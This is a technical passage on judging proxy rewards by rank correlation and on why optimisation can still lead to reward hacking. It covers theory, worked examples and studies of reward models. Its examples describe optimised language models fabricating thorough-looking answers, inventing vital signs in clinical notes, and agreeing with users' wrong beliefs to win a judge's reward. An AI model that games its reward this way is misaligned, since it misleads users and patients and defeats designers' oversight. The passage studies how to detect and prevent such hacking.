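A high rank correlation does not guarantee a good first choice. Ou and Dümbgen (2026), in *Can Tabular Foundation Models Guide Exploration in Robot Policy Learning?*, measured both the correlation and the quality of the first choice. Their system improves a simulated robot's policy by generating 256 slightly different versions and predicting the return of each from a few versions it has already run. It then runs only the version with the highest prediction.

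To check the predictions, the predicted and true rankings of the 256 versions were compared using Spearman's rho, which was 0.73 at one stage of training and 0.97 at a later one. The chosen version's position in the true ranking was also recorded over all stages.

| True position of the chosen version | System | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best 20% | 63.5% | 20% |
| Next 20% | 28.2% | 20% |
| Remaining 60% | 8.2% | 60% |

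The system chose much better than chance, but more than a third of its choices were outside the best fifth. If predictions and returns were jointly normal, even a rho of 0.73 would put the choice in the best fifth about 95% of the time. The correlation may have been much lower in some rounds, or the predictions may have been least accurate for the versions they rated highest. The percentiles don't measure how much return a poor choice lost, which could be very little if the policies were nearly identical.

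Each candidate has only one first choice in a list of 12 trajectories, and a random order has a 25% chance of putting one of the expert's best three first. To get better evidence, the designer can show the expert 20 groups of four trajectories and ask only for the best in each. A candidate that chooses at random will match the expert in five groups on average, and in nine or more only about 4% of the time.

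### Confirming the winner on fresh items

The simplest way to correct the winner's inflated score is to score it again on items that weren't used to choose it. Hu and Tang did this with 64 fresh questions for each starting and final instruction. The average bias in the measured gain disappeared, and the typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 percentage points. A sample this small still leaves noise as large as many of the gains.

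Splitting a small set in half, to choose on one part and confirm on the other, is less attractive. When Hu and Tang did this with 16 questions, the final instructions were 1.6 points worse than with simple keep-if-better selection, though the difference was not significant. Collecting more items is better if the expert has time.

The items must also be new to the candidate, which is easy to overlook when the candidate is a learned reward model. Zhang and colleagues found that one collection's training set contained 68% of the ratings in another collection's test set. A caption score trained on that training set reached a tau of 0.613 on that test set, and 0.576 after they removed the duplicates and retrained it. Fresh items also stop being fresh if a designer changes a reward after seeing its result on them.

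### A worked decision

In this invented example, a designer has three candidates and needs one that orders at least 70% of pairs correctly, which means an underlying tau of at least 0.4. Before the expert ranks anything, the designer writes down a rule:

1. Rank 12 trajectories. Reject any candidate whose 95% interval is entirely below 0.4.
2. If only one candidate is left, or one leads every rival by a difference whose interval excludes zero, retain it. Otherwise collect 12 more trajectories and retain the candidate with the highest tau on all 24.
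3. Score the retained candidate on 20 fresh trajectories. Train on it if the interval is entirely above 0.4, and reject it if the interval is entirely below. Otherwise collect another 20, once only.

The table gives each candidate's ranks for the first 12 trajectories, numbered in the expert's order.

| Trajectory | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
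| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

| Candidate | Discordant pairs | Tau | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.73 | 0.43 to 0.88 |
| B | 14 | 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.81 |
| C | 36 | −0.09 | −0.50 to 0.35 |

The designer rejects C, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to stop and train on A. A's uncorrected interval is entirely above 0.4, but A is the best of three candidates, and a Bonferroni correction for three widens the interval to 0.35 to 0.90.

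A leads B by 0.15. Leaving out each trajectory in turn, for both candidates at once, gives 12 differences between 0.11 and 0.22. Multiplying the sum of their squared deviations from their mean by 11/12 and taking the square root gives the *jackknife* standard error, 0.12. The interval for the difference is therefore about −0.08 to 0.38, which includes zero, so the designer collects 12 more trajectories.

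The 24 trajectories form 276 pairs. A has 62 discordant pairs (tau 0.55) and B has 54 (tau 0.61), so the designer keeps B. The difference could easily be due to chance, but if the two are nearly equal, the choice between them matters little.

On the 20 fresh trajectories, B has 32 discordant pairs out of 190. Its tau is 0.66, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.81, and the designer trains on B. The interval needs no correction for the number of candidates, because B was the only one tested on these trajectories.

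This test is hard to pass with only 20 trajectories. B needed a tau of about 0.64, which a candidate with an underlying tau of 0.6 would reach only a little more than a third of the time. If 43 pairs had been discordant, B's tau would have been 0.55, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.73, and the designer would have collected the other 20 trajectories. The rule allows this only once because each extra check gives a bad candidate another chance to pass. If B had failed, the designer could still have tried A on the same fresh trajectories, but would have had to count that as a second test and use a stricter limit.

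## Why a proxy that ranks well can fail once it is optimised

Suppose a designer ranks ten traffic policies using average speed as the proxy. Nine let the cars on the ramp merge, some more smoothly than others, and the tenth stops those cars altogether. The proxy orders the first nine correctly but puts the tenth in first place, although it is the worst under the true objective.

| True rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
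|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy rank | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Suppose a proxy ranks nine of ten policies in the correct order but gives its highest score to the tenth, which is the worst under the true objective. The tenth policy forms a discordant pair with each of the other nine, and the remaining 36 pairs are concordant, so Kendall's tau is (36 − 9)/45 = 0.60. Only 30,239 of the 3,628,800 possible orders have nine or fewer discordant pairs, so the two-sided p-value is 0.017. The proxy passes the significance test, but a designer who picks the policy with the highest proxy score gets the worst of the ten.

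This failure is not due to chance, so stricter thresholds and fresh items would not fix it. If the proxy ranks the worst of n policies first and makes no other error, tau is 1 − 4/n. Tau would therefore rise to 0.87 with 30 policies and 0.96 with 100, although the proxy's top-ranked policy would still be the worst. Weighted tau, with weights from the proxy's ranking, is 0.37 in the original example, which is a clearer warning. But if the designer had not thought to include a policy that stops the ramp, every version of tau would have been 1.

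### The correlation changes with the behaviour

A correlation describes how two rewards vary together across a particular distribution of behaviour. Training on the proxy changes that distribution by making high-scoring behaviour more common.

Suppose a language model gives three kinds of answer. Poor answers score 0 on both the proxy and the true objective, and good answers score 1 on both. Fabricated answers that look thorough score 2 on the proxy but −1 on the true objective. The reference policy fabricates one answer in a hundred. The table shows how the correlation changes as optimisation makes fabrication more common.

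| Policy | Poor | Good | Fabricated | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Lightly optimised | 10% | 80% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.35 |
| Strongly optimised | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 0.00 | −1 |
| Fully optimised | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | −1.00 | undefined |

The policy that maximises the proxy fabricates every answer, even though Pearson's r is 0.83 and tau-b is 0.92 under the reference policy. A designer who draws 12 answers from the reference policy has an 89% chance of seeing no fabricated answer, in which case both coefficients in that sample will almost certainly be 1.

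The lightly optimised policy is better than the reference policy, even though the proxy correlates negatively with the true objective on its answers. It improved mostly by replacing poor answers with good ones, and good answers are now so common that the remaining variation is largely between good and fabricated answers. A negative correlation during training is therefore a warning about the next step of optimisation, and it can appear before the policy becomes worse than the one it started from.

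### Hacking despite a positive correlation

Pan and colleagues tested whether reward hacking occurs only when the proxy and the true reward are weakly or negatively correlated. For a given network size, they took one checkpoint from the first 1% of training and another from the point where the proxy reward was highest. They ran each checkpoint 30 times and calculated Pearson's r between the proxy and true returns.

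The correlation was usually lower for the trained checkpoint than for the early one, but it was still high, and hacking occurred anyway. Only one of the four settings had a negative correlation, the traffic task with velocity in place of commute time. The correlation was still somewhat informative, since the most highly correlated proxies did not lead to hacking and the negatively correlated one led to the most. But four settings are very few. Small differences between checkpoints also mean little, because a Pearson correlation of 0.5 from 30 runs has a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.73.

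These correlations also compare runs of the same policy, whereas hacking involves a change from one policy to another. Suppose an early policy has three runs with proxy returns of 1, 2 and 3 and true returns of 5, 6 and 7. A later policy has proxy returns of 6, 7 and 8 and true returns of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 1 within each policy, so a designer who ranks runs of only one policy cannot see that moving from the first to the second raises the average proxy return by 5 and lowers the average true return by 4. Pooling the six runs gives a tau of −0.2.

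True reward can also fall suddenly. Five of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested lowered true reward, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size, a change they call a phase transition. A correlation measured on smaller networks would have given little warning of the fall.

The true reward can also fall without the proxy reward rising. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic policy choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward dropped. In the COVID simulation, a policy with better information from more frequent testing reached a similar proxy reward but a slightly lower true reward. This makes the problem hard to notice from the proxy alone, and Pan and colleagues tried to detect it by comparing each new policy with a trusted one.

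### Almost every proxy misorders some policies

A designer might hope to find a proxy with no discordant pairs (Q = 0). Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward *unhackable* on a set of policies if there are no such pairs, meaning that no policy in the set is better than another by the proxy and worse by the true reward. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may fail to distinguish some policies.

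They prove that when the set contains every policy that can choose its actions at random, the only unhackable pairs of rewards are those that order all policies identically and those in which one reward gives every policy the same value.

In the driving example, changing the value of a crash from −50 to −100 keeps the three single trips in the same order but reverses some comparisons between the parked car and policies that mix safe trips and crashes. To match staying parked, such a policy needs 83% of its trips to be safe under a proxy that uses −50, but 91% under a true objective that uses −100. If its share of safe trips is between those figures, the policy is better than parking under the proxy but worse under the true objective.

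The general argument works the same way. If two rewards have no discordant pairs, they must share a best policy and a worst policy. An agent can follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, and raising λ from 0 to 1 steadily raises its value on both rewards. Any other policy has the same value as one of these mixtures on the first reward and as one, possibly different, on the second. If those mixtures have λ = 0.6 and λ = 0.4 respectively, the mixture with λ = 0.5 is worse than the policy on the first reward and better on the second, so the two form a discordant pair. With no discordant pairs, the two values of λ must therefore match for every policy, which means the rewards rank all policies identically.

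In this argument, the agent chooses between the two policies once, at the start of a run. An ordinary policy chooses an action separately at each step, so Skalse and colleagues use a different proof for those policies, which relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. The proof covers any set that contains some policy and all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. Considering only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones, therefore does not avoid the problem.

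For any finite list of policies that do not all behave identically, however, every true reward has some proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to it. In the earlier cleaning robot example, suppose all three rooms are truly worth 1 and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, it has eight possible policies, and no two of them form a discordant pair.

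But if policies can also act at random, one might clean only the attic, nine times in ten, which gives it a proxy value and a true value of 0.9. Another might always clean the kitchen and clean the attic half the time, which gives it a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 1.5. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, although its true value is lower. A tau of 1 on a list of policies therefore does not guarantee the same agreement across all the policies that training could produce.

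Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. A discordant pair does harm only if training encounters it, and some pairs involve behaviour with a low proxy reward that an agent would hardly ever discover, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring pairs whose true values are nearly equal, or weighting discordant pairs by how likely training is to encounter them. The second suggestion amounts to a tau weighted towards the policies along the training path. This is probably the measure a designer would most like to have, but those policies can't be reliably identified before training.

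### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the informal rule that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of why the true reward can rise at first and fall later as a proxy is optimised.

A policy's *occupancy measure* gives how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. This makes each policy a point in a high-dimensional space. The possible points form a solid with flat sides, because the environment's rules limit what an agent can do, and each corner is a deterministic policy. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies along that direction.

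The difference between the proxy and the true reward is then the angle between their directions, ignoring any part of a reward that cannot affect the order of policies. At 0°, the two rewards order all policies identically. At any angle below 90°, a step straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. But the agent eventually reaches a side and can no longer go straight. It then has to move along the side in a direction that still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward.

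A two-dimensional example shows both stages. An agent has 96 units of effort to divide between useful work, x, and display, y. Each unit of work takes 4 units of effort, and each unit of display takes 3. The true reward is x and the proxy is 3x + 4y, so the angle between their directions is 53°.

| Stage | Useful work (true reward) | Display | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 4 | 25 |
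| All effort in use | 12 | 16 | 100 |
| Proxy maximum | 0 | 32 | 128 |

While the agent has spare effort, it can increase both useful work and display. Once it has none left, it can raise the proxy only by shifting effort from work to display, and it ends up doing less useful work than it did at the start.

With a proxy of 5x + 3y, the angle is 31° and the agent moves the other way, towards 24 units of work and no display. The direction switches at 37°. A small change in the weights near that angle hardly affects how the proxy ranks ordinary behaviour, but moves the final policy from one corner to the opposite one.

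Karwowski and colleagues looked for this rise and fall in small gridworlds, tree-shaped environments and environments with random transitions. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in different proportions, then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail, because random mixtures are unlike rewards that people design, and the count includes drops of any size.

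The geometry also suggests when to stop training. If the designer knows only that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, a step is safe for every possible true reward as long as its own direction is less than 90° − θ from the proxy's. The rule is therefore to stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction).

In the work-and-display example, the first proxy has a length of 5, so the limit is 5 × 0.8 = 4. The gain per unit of distance is 5 at first but only 1.4 along the side, which is below the limit, so the rule stops the agent when it reaches the side, at 12 units of work. With the second proxy, the agent also stops at the side, at about 15 units, although it would have reached 24 by continuing. In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They recommend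 it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

The rule needs an upper limit on θ, and a short ranking gives only a very loose one. If the differences between the ranked policies were spread evenly over all directions, a proxy at angle θ would misorder a fraction θ/180° of the pairs, so tau would equal 1 − θ/90°. A tau of 0.5 on twelve policies would then suggest an angle of 45°, but its 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.76 corresponds to angles from 82° down to 22°. At 82° the designer would have to stop as soon as the proxy's rate of gain fell by about 1%. Real lists of policies vary in only a few directions, so even this conversion is optimistic. If the true angle is larger than the assumed limit, stopping early may not prevent the damage at all.

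### A guarantee for policies close to the reference

The arguments so far put no limit on how far the agent's policy can change. But according to *Correlated Proxies*, a correlation can guarantee an improvement if the new policy stays close enough to the reference policy.

It defines a proxy as *r-correlated* if the proxy and true rewards have a Pearson correlation of r, above 0, across the individual states and actions that the reference policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere, so the definition is much easier to satisfy than unhackability. It also fits how people usually choose proxies. Someone who picks average speed as the proxy for a traffic system is probably thinking of ordinary human driving, where higher speeds mean shorter commutes.

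The distance between the policies is the *chi-squared divergence*, χ². To calculate it, we square the new policy's frequency for each state and action, divide by the reference policy's frequency, add up the results and subtract 1. Identical policies have a χ² of 0. A policy that always gives an answer the reference policy gives 1% of the time has a χ² of 1/0.01 − 1 = 99.

Let D be the new policy's average true reward minus the reference policy's, and let D′ be the same difference on the proxy. Let σ and σ′ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy. The theorem is

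D/σ ≥ (1/r) × (D′/σ′ − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

The square root is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and this penalty shrinks as the correlation gets stronger. Whenever the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have gone up.

| Policy | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly optimised | 1.3 | at least 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Strongly optimised | 24.5 | at least −0.51 | −0.48 |
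| Fully optimised | 99 | at least −1.62 | −1.48 |

The theorem guarantees an improvement over the reference only for the lightly optimised policy. The other two policies are worse than the reference.

The theorem assumes that the new policy does only what the reference policy might also do, because χ² would otherwise be infinite. It also uses the exact values of r and the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy, but a designer would have only estimates. It does not show that any policy with a positive guarantee exists.

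The proof depends on Pearson's r because a policy's value is an average, and averages depend on the sizes of rewards. When both rewards are standardised, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with it. Changing the policy can shift the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), which limits how much of the proxy's gain can be spurious.

Kendall's tau gives no such limit because it depends only on the order of the rewards, not their sizes. If the true reward for fabricated answers were −100 instead of −1, tau-b under the reference policy would still be 0.92, but Pearson's r would fall from 0.83 to −0.24, and the theorem would no longer apply. Converting tau to r requires an assumption about the data's distribution, such as joint normality, which a rare and disastrous exploit would violate. Also, r here compares single steps, while a screen usually ranks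 whole trajectories. This difference disappears for a language model that gives one answer to each prompt, because the whole answer counts as a single step.

Using Pearson's r does not solve the sampling problem, however. A sample of 12 answers with no fabrication has an r of 1 whether fabrication is worth −1 or −100. The theorem gives a guarantee when the correlation is known, but learning the correlation may require seeing the rare behaviour that a small sample misses.

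*Correlated Proxies* also tests training with a penalty based on χ². In each of five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on it without a penalty led to reward hacking. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
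| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented hacking in all five. It also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. In the language-model test, the true reward came from a larger reward model, not from people. All these results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. They show that a good setting existed, but a designer who cannot measure the true reward might not have found it.

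Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two policies' choices of action. KL grows more slowly than χ² when a policy starts doing something the reference policy rarely does. Comparing only actions can also miss gradual drift. In the glucose task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy by that measure while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in the states the policy reached worked much better there.

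*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition of hacking and proves that the best policy for its repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy. This guarantee is much weaker than unhackability because it still allows discordant pairs.

### Training for the worst reward that fits the correlation

A designer who knows only the proxy's correlation r with the true reward could also train for the worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train a policy to do as well as possible on the least favourable one.

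They derive a formula for that worst case. In the same notation, and writing G for the standardised proxy gain D′/σ′, the guarantee becomes

D/σ ≥ rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

For the lightly optimised policy in the example, the new formula guarantees a gain of 0.22, which equals the actual gain. The earlier theorem guaranteed 0.19. The new guarantee is never lower than the old one, but both are positive exactly when G is greater than √((1 − r²)χ²), so the new formula does not certify any additional policies as improvements. This condition is the geometric stopping rule in another form. If r is the cosine of an angle θ and √χ² is the distance, the proxy gain per unit of distance has to exceed sin θ, which equals √(1 − r²).

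Liu and colleagues tested their method on the same five environments. Its policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the χ² penalty, which is unsurprising because the method trains for worst-case reward. They were also competitive on the true reward, which matters more because it suggests that the added caution sacrificed little true reward in these tasks.

A second version of the method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown weights. This rules out implausible worst cases and shows the designer which features a policy is vulnerable to. It did less well when the test rewards included features missing from the proxy, which is a serious weakness because proxies often fail by leaving something out.

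Both versions still require knowing r. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and they note that there is no principled way to choose the best one. The method also has no information about the true reward in places the reference policy never visits, so the reward there could be arbitrarily bad. They excluded trajectories that reached such places from the worst-case scores and reported how often each policy visited them.

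Some of these visits came from a practical fault in the original method. The χ² penalty uses a second neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state, and that network was trained too little to recognise unfamiliar behaviour. Training it for longer made these visits much less frequent.

### Labelling what an optimised model would produce

Another approach is to correct the proxy with a few trusted evaluations before training on it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask in *How to post-train on a surrogate* which outputs an expert should evaluate when the proxy is a language model judge.

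In a simplified version of the problem, 1% of a model's outputs are bad, and the judge scores them 1 point above the good ones although they are worth 1 point less. Before training, the judge's mean squared error on the model's outputs is only 0.04. Training multiplies each output's probability by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of the optimisation, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 5, the share of bad outputs rises from 1% to 60%. If the expert labels outputs sampled before training, only one label in a hundred will be for a bad output, and finding every kind of bad output takes roughly 100 times as many labels as the best possible method.

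Their alternative is *envelope sampling*. For each output, they calculate the highest probability it could have after training on any reward reasonably close to the judge's. They draw the outputs for the expert in proportion to these probabilities. In practice, they train a model on the uncorrected judge and draw from its outputs, accepting unlikely ones more often. The method requires optimising the proxy once before correcting it, so it takes more work than ranking a dozen existing trajectories.

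In a controlled test, a model answered 58 trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising the model against this judge raised its error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers still left the error rate above 33%, while correcting it with 256 labels from envelope sampling brought the rate down to 2.1%.

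A more realistic test used clinical notes written from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The judge rewarded notes for being complete, including for listing vital signs, so a model could raise its score by inventing vital signs. Another language model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When those eight were ordinary notes, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. When they came from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0%.

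The trusted labels in that test came from a stronger language model instead of physicians, and the results average only three training runs. Note quality, as rated by the same model, was 0.651 before training, 0.658 after training with envelope sampling, and 0.563 after training with ordinary notes. The method's benefit was therefore almost entirely in preventing a decline in quality.

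## Whether good ranking predicts good results after training

The theory explains how a proxy with a high rank correlation can fail. To find out how often this happens in practice, researchers score several reward models offline, use each one to train a policy or select responses, and compare the ranking by offline score with the ranking by results. Here n is the number of reward models, which is seldom above ten because training is expensive.

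### Ten reward models with artificial errors

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same language model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the true objective and the other nine as proxies. This gave them 90 pairs of a proxy and a true objective without collecting new human judgments.

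For each proxy, they measured accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They also optimised a policy against the proxy, once with best-of-N and once with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. They set PPO's usual penalty for moving away from the original model to zero.

Exact regret requires the best possible policy, which nobody can compute for a language model. Wen and colleagues therefore use the *normalised drop ratio*:

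NDR = (J(proxy) − J(start)) / (J(true) − J(start))

J is the average true reward of a policy. The three policies are the one optimised on the proxy, the one before optimisation, and the one optimised on the true objective with the same settings. Suppose the original policy scores 5, training on the proxy raises this to 7, and training on the true objective raises it to 10. The gains are 2 and 5, so the ratio is 2/5 = 0.4. Despite its name, a higher ratio is better. It is 1 if training on the proxy does as well as training on the true objective, 0 if it leaves the average true reward unchanged, and negative if it makes the policy worse. The baseline is the score the same algorithm reaches when trained on the true objective, which may be well below the best possible.

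| Method | Kendall's tau between accuracy and result | Pearson's r | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| PPO | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The last column gives the average of 1 divided by the rank of the policy that the most accurate proxy produced. This average would be 1 if that policy always ranked first, 0.5 if it always ranked second, and 0.31 if the proxy were chosen at random from the nine. Picking the most accurate proxy is much better than guessing, though it often misses the proxy that produces the best policy.

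The 90 pairs provide fewer than 90 independent observations. Two reward models agree on the same share of responses whichever one is treated as the true objective, so there are only 45 different accuracies, all from the same ten models. With n = 10, the 95% interval is about 0.25 to 0.87 for best-of-N and −0.02 to 0.77 for PPO. These intervals are rough because swapping which model is the true objective adds some information that a single ranking of ten models would lack.

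The artificial errors probably also make accuracy look like a better predictor of results after training than it is. Reversing labels at random spreads mistakes over all kinds of responses, whereas a real reward model may have a systematic weakness that optimisation can exploit.

### More responses for each prompt

Wen and colleagues also tried to make the offline test more predictive. Ranking five responses to each prompt instead of two helped most. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each offline measure and the result after training.

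| Offline measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Accuracy, five responses | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Kendall's tau, five responses | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Pearson's r, five responses | 0.663 ± 0.012 | 0.685 ± 0.016 |
| NDCG, five responses | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 |

The average gain is small, but the results vary less than half as much for most measures. The choice of formula hardly matters once there are five responses. A designer would gain more from collecting more responses than from replacing Kendall's tau with another rank measure.

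Ranking five responses takes more effort than ranking two, so a fair comparison holds total effort fixed. When the total number of responses was held constant, more responses per prompt usually predicted the result better than more prompts did, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. When the number of noisy pairwise comparisons was held constant, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-N, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

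How well a test predicted results also depended on the quality of the responses it compared. The most predictive tests compared middling responses with poor ones for best-of-N, and very good responses with middling ones for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO moves the policy further, so the policy ends up writing responses near the top of the true ranking, which the proxy has to order correctly. Drawing the test responses from the model being optimised made no consistent difference.

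The prompts used for screening should resemble those the policy will face, at least for best-of-N. Accuracy on maths prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on maths, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four kinds of prompt. Matching the prompts had no such benefit for PPO, where maths accuracy had a correlation of only 0.15 with maths results.

### What random noise would predict

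The simplest model of an imperfect proxy is the true reward plus independent noise. If both follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ for the true reward and s for the noise, then each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

d = σ² / (σ² + s²)

points of true reward. Wen and colleagues calculate the relation between d and accuracy numerically, but it has a short formula. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is √d, and for bell-curve variables Kendall's tau is the angle whose sine is the correlation, divided by 90°. Therefore

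d = sin²(90° × tau).

The fraction of the proxy's gain that is real, d, is 0.25 when tau is 0.33, 0.5 when tau is 0.5, and 0.90 when tau is 0.8.

If this model were right, optimisation would never lower the true reward, which would keep rising at a fraction d of the proxy's rate. The experiments only sometimes matched this prediction. With one reward model as the true objective, the true score hardly fell as best-of-N became stronger. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, including some of similar accuracy. Independent noise cannot cause such a fall, so the errors must have been concentrated among the responses that the proxies scored highest. An average over all pairs cannot reveal this concentration.

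### Nine reward models and human voters

Wen and colleagues' experiment uses a reward model in place of human judgement. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked people instead. They used each of nine well-known reward models to train the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers paired the response it scored highest with another of the 16. They then trained the language model on these pairs using *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that learns from a fixed set of such pairs.

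The team put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and collected 12,190 votes over six days. The offline data were about 16,000 earlier votes on answers from 20 other language models. In the next table, accuracy is the share of those earlier votes that a reward model predicted correctly. The tau column compares the reward model's ranking of the 20 language models with the voters' ranking.

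| Reward model | Accuracy | Tau over 20 language models | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.78 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.57 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.52 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.77 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.72 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.56 | 1173 |
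| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.68 | 1172 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178 without this training, so four of the nine reward models did not improve it. The scores have 95% intervals of about ±10 points, so the order within the top four and within the bottom four is largely uncertain.

Reward model accuracy and the final score have a tau-b of 0.54 (p = 0.057, interval about 0.02 to 0.83), which is fairly good evidence that accuracy helps. The most accurate reward model also produced the best policy.

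The reward model with the highest tau, Skywork-Gemma-27B, produced one of the worst trained models. That model scored 43 points below the best one, which means it would win about 44% of votes against it. Across all nine reward models, the rank correlation between tau and the final score is only 0.20 (tau-b, p = 0.54), and Frick and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two.

This doesn't count against Kendall's tau as a formula, because the items ranked were whole language models. To rank them, a reward model needs only to be right on average over hundreds of answers, so many individual errors can cancel. But during training it has to choose between answers to the same prompt from the same model. Skywork-Gemma-27B was the worst of the nine at this kind of task, with an accuracy of 56.6%. A designer who screens a proxy with Kendall's tau should therefore rank items like those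 the optimiser will choose between.

Frick and colleagues' headline figure is a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the final scores. With nine reward models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. They also examined many combinations of measure and prompt type, including 49 on the human votes alone. The best of 49 useless measures, all unrelated to each other, would have a correlation of about 0.7 with nine results on average. The real measures overlap heavily, so chance would inflate the best of them by less. Accuracy was also an obvious measure to try, and overall accuracy alone has a correlation of 0.71 with the scores in the table.

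The same caution applies to their finding that a reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompt predicts results better than its average accuracy does, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Their explanation, that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain, is sensible but would need testing on other reward models.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training for these nine reward models, which Frick and colleagues had picked from among its strong performers. Using DPO also limits what the study can show about reinforcement learning. DPO learns from responses that the original model wrote, so the policy has less opportunity to find new ones that exploit the reward model.

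### Strong reward models and the effect of adding weak ones

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested a harder benchmark, in which a reward model usually has to find the one correct response among four. They used 113 reward models for best-of-N, each choosing among 16 responses from the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT. Benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with average results on seven sets of tasks. The confidence interval would be 0.82 to 0.91 if the 113 models were independent, but many were closely related models that the team had trained itself.

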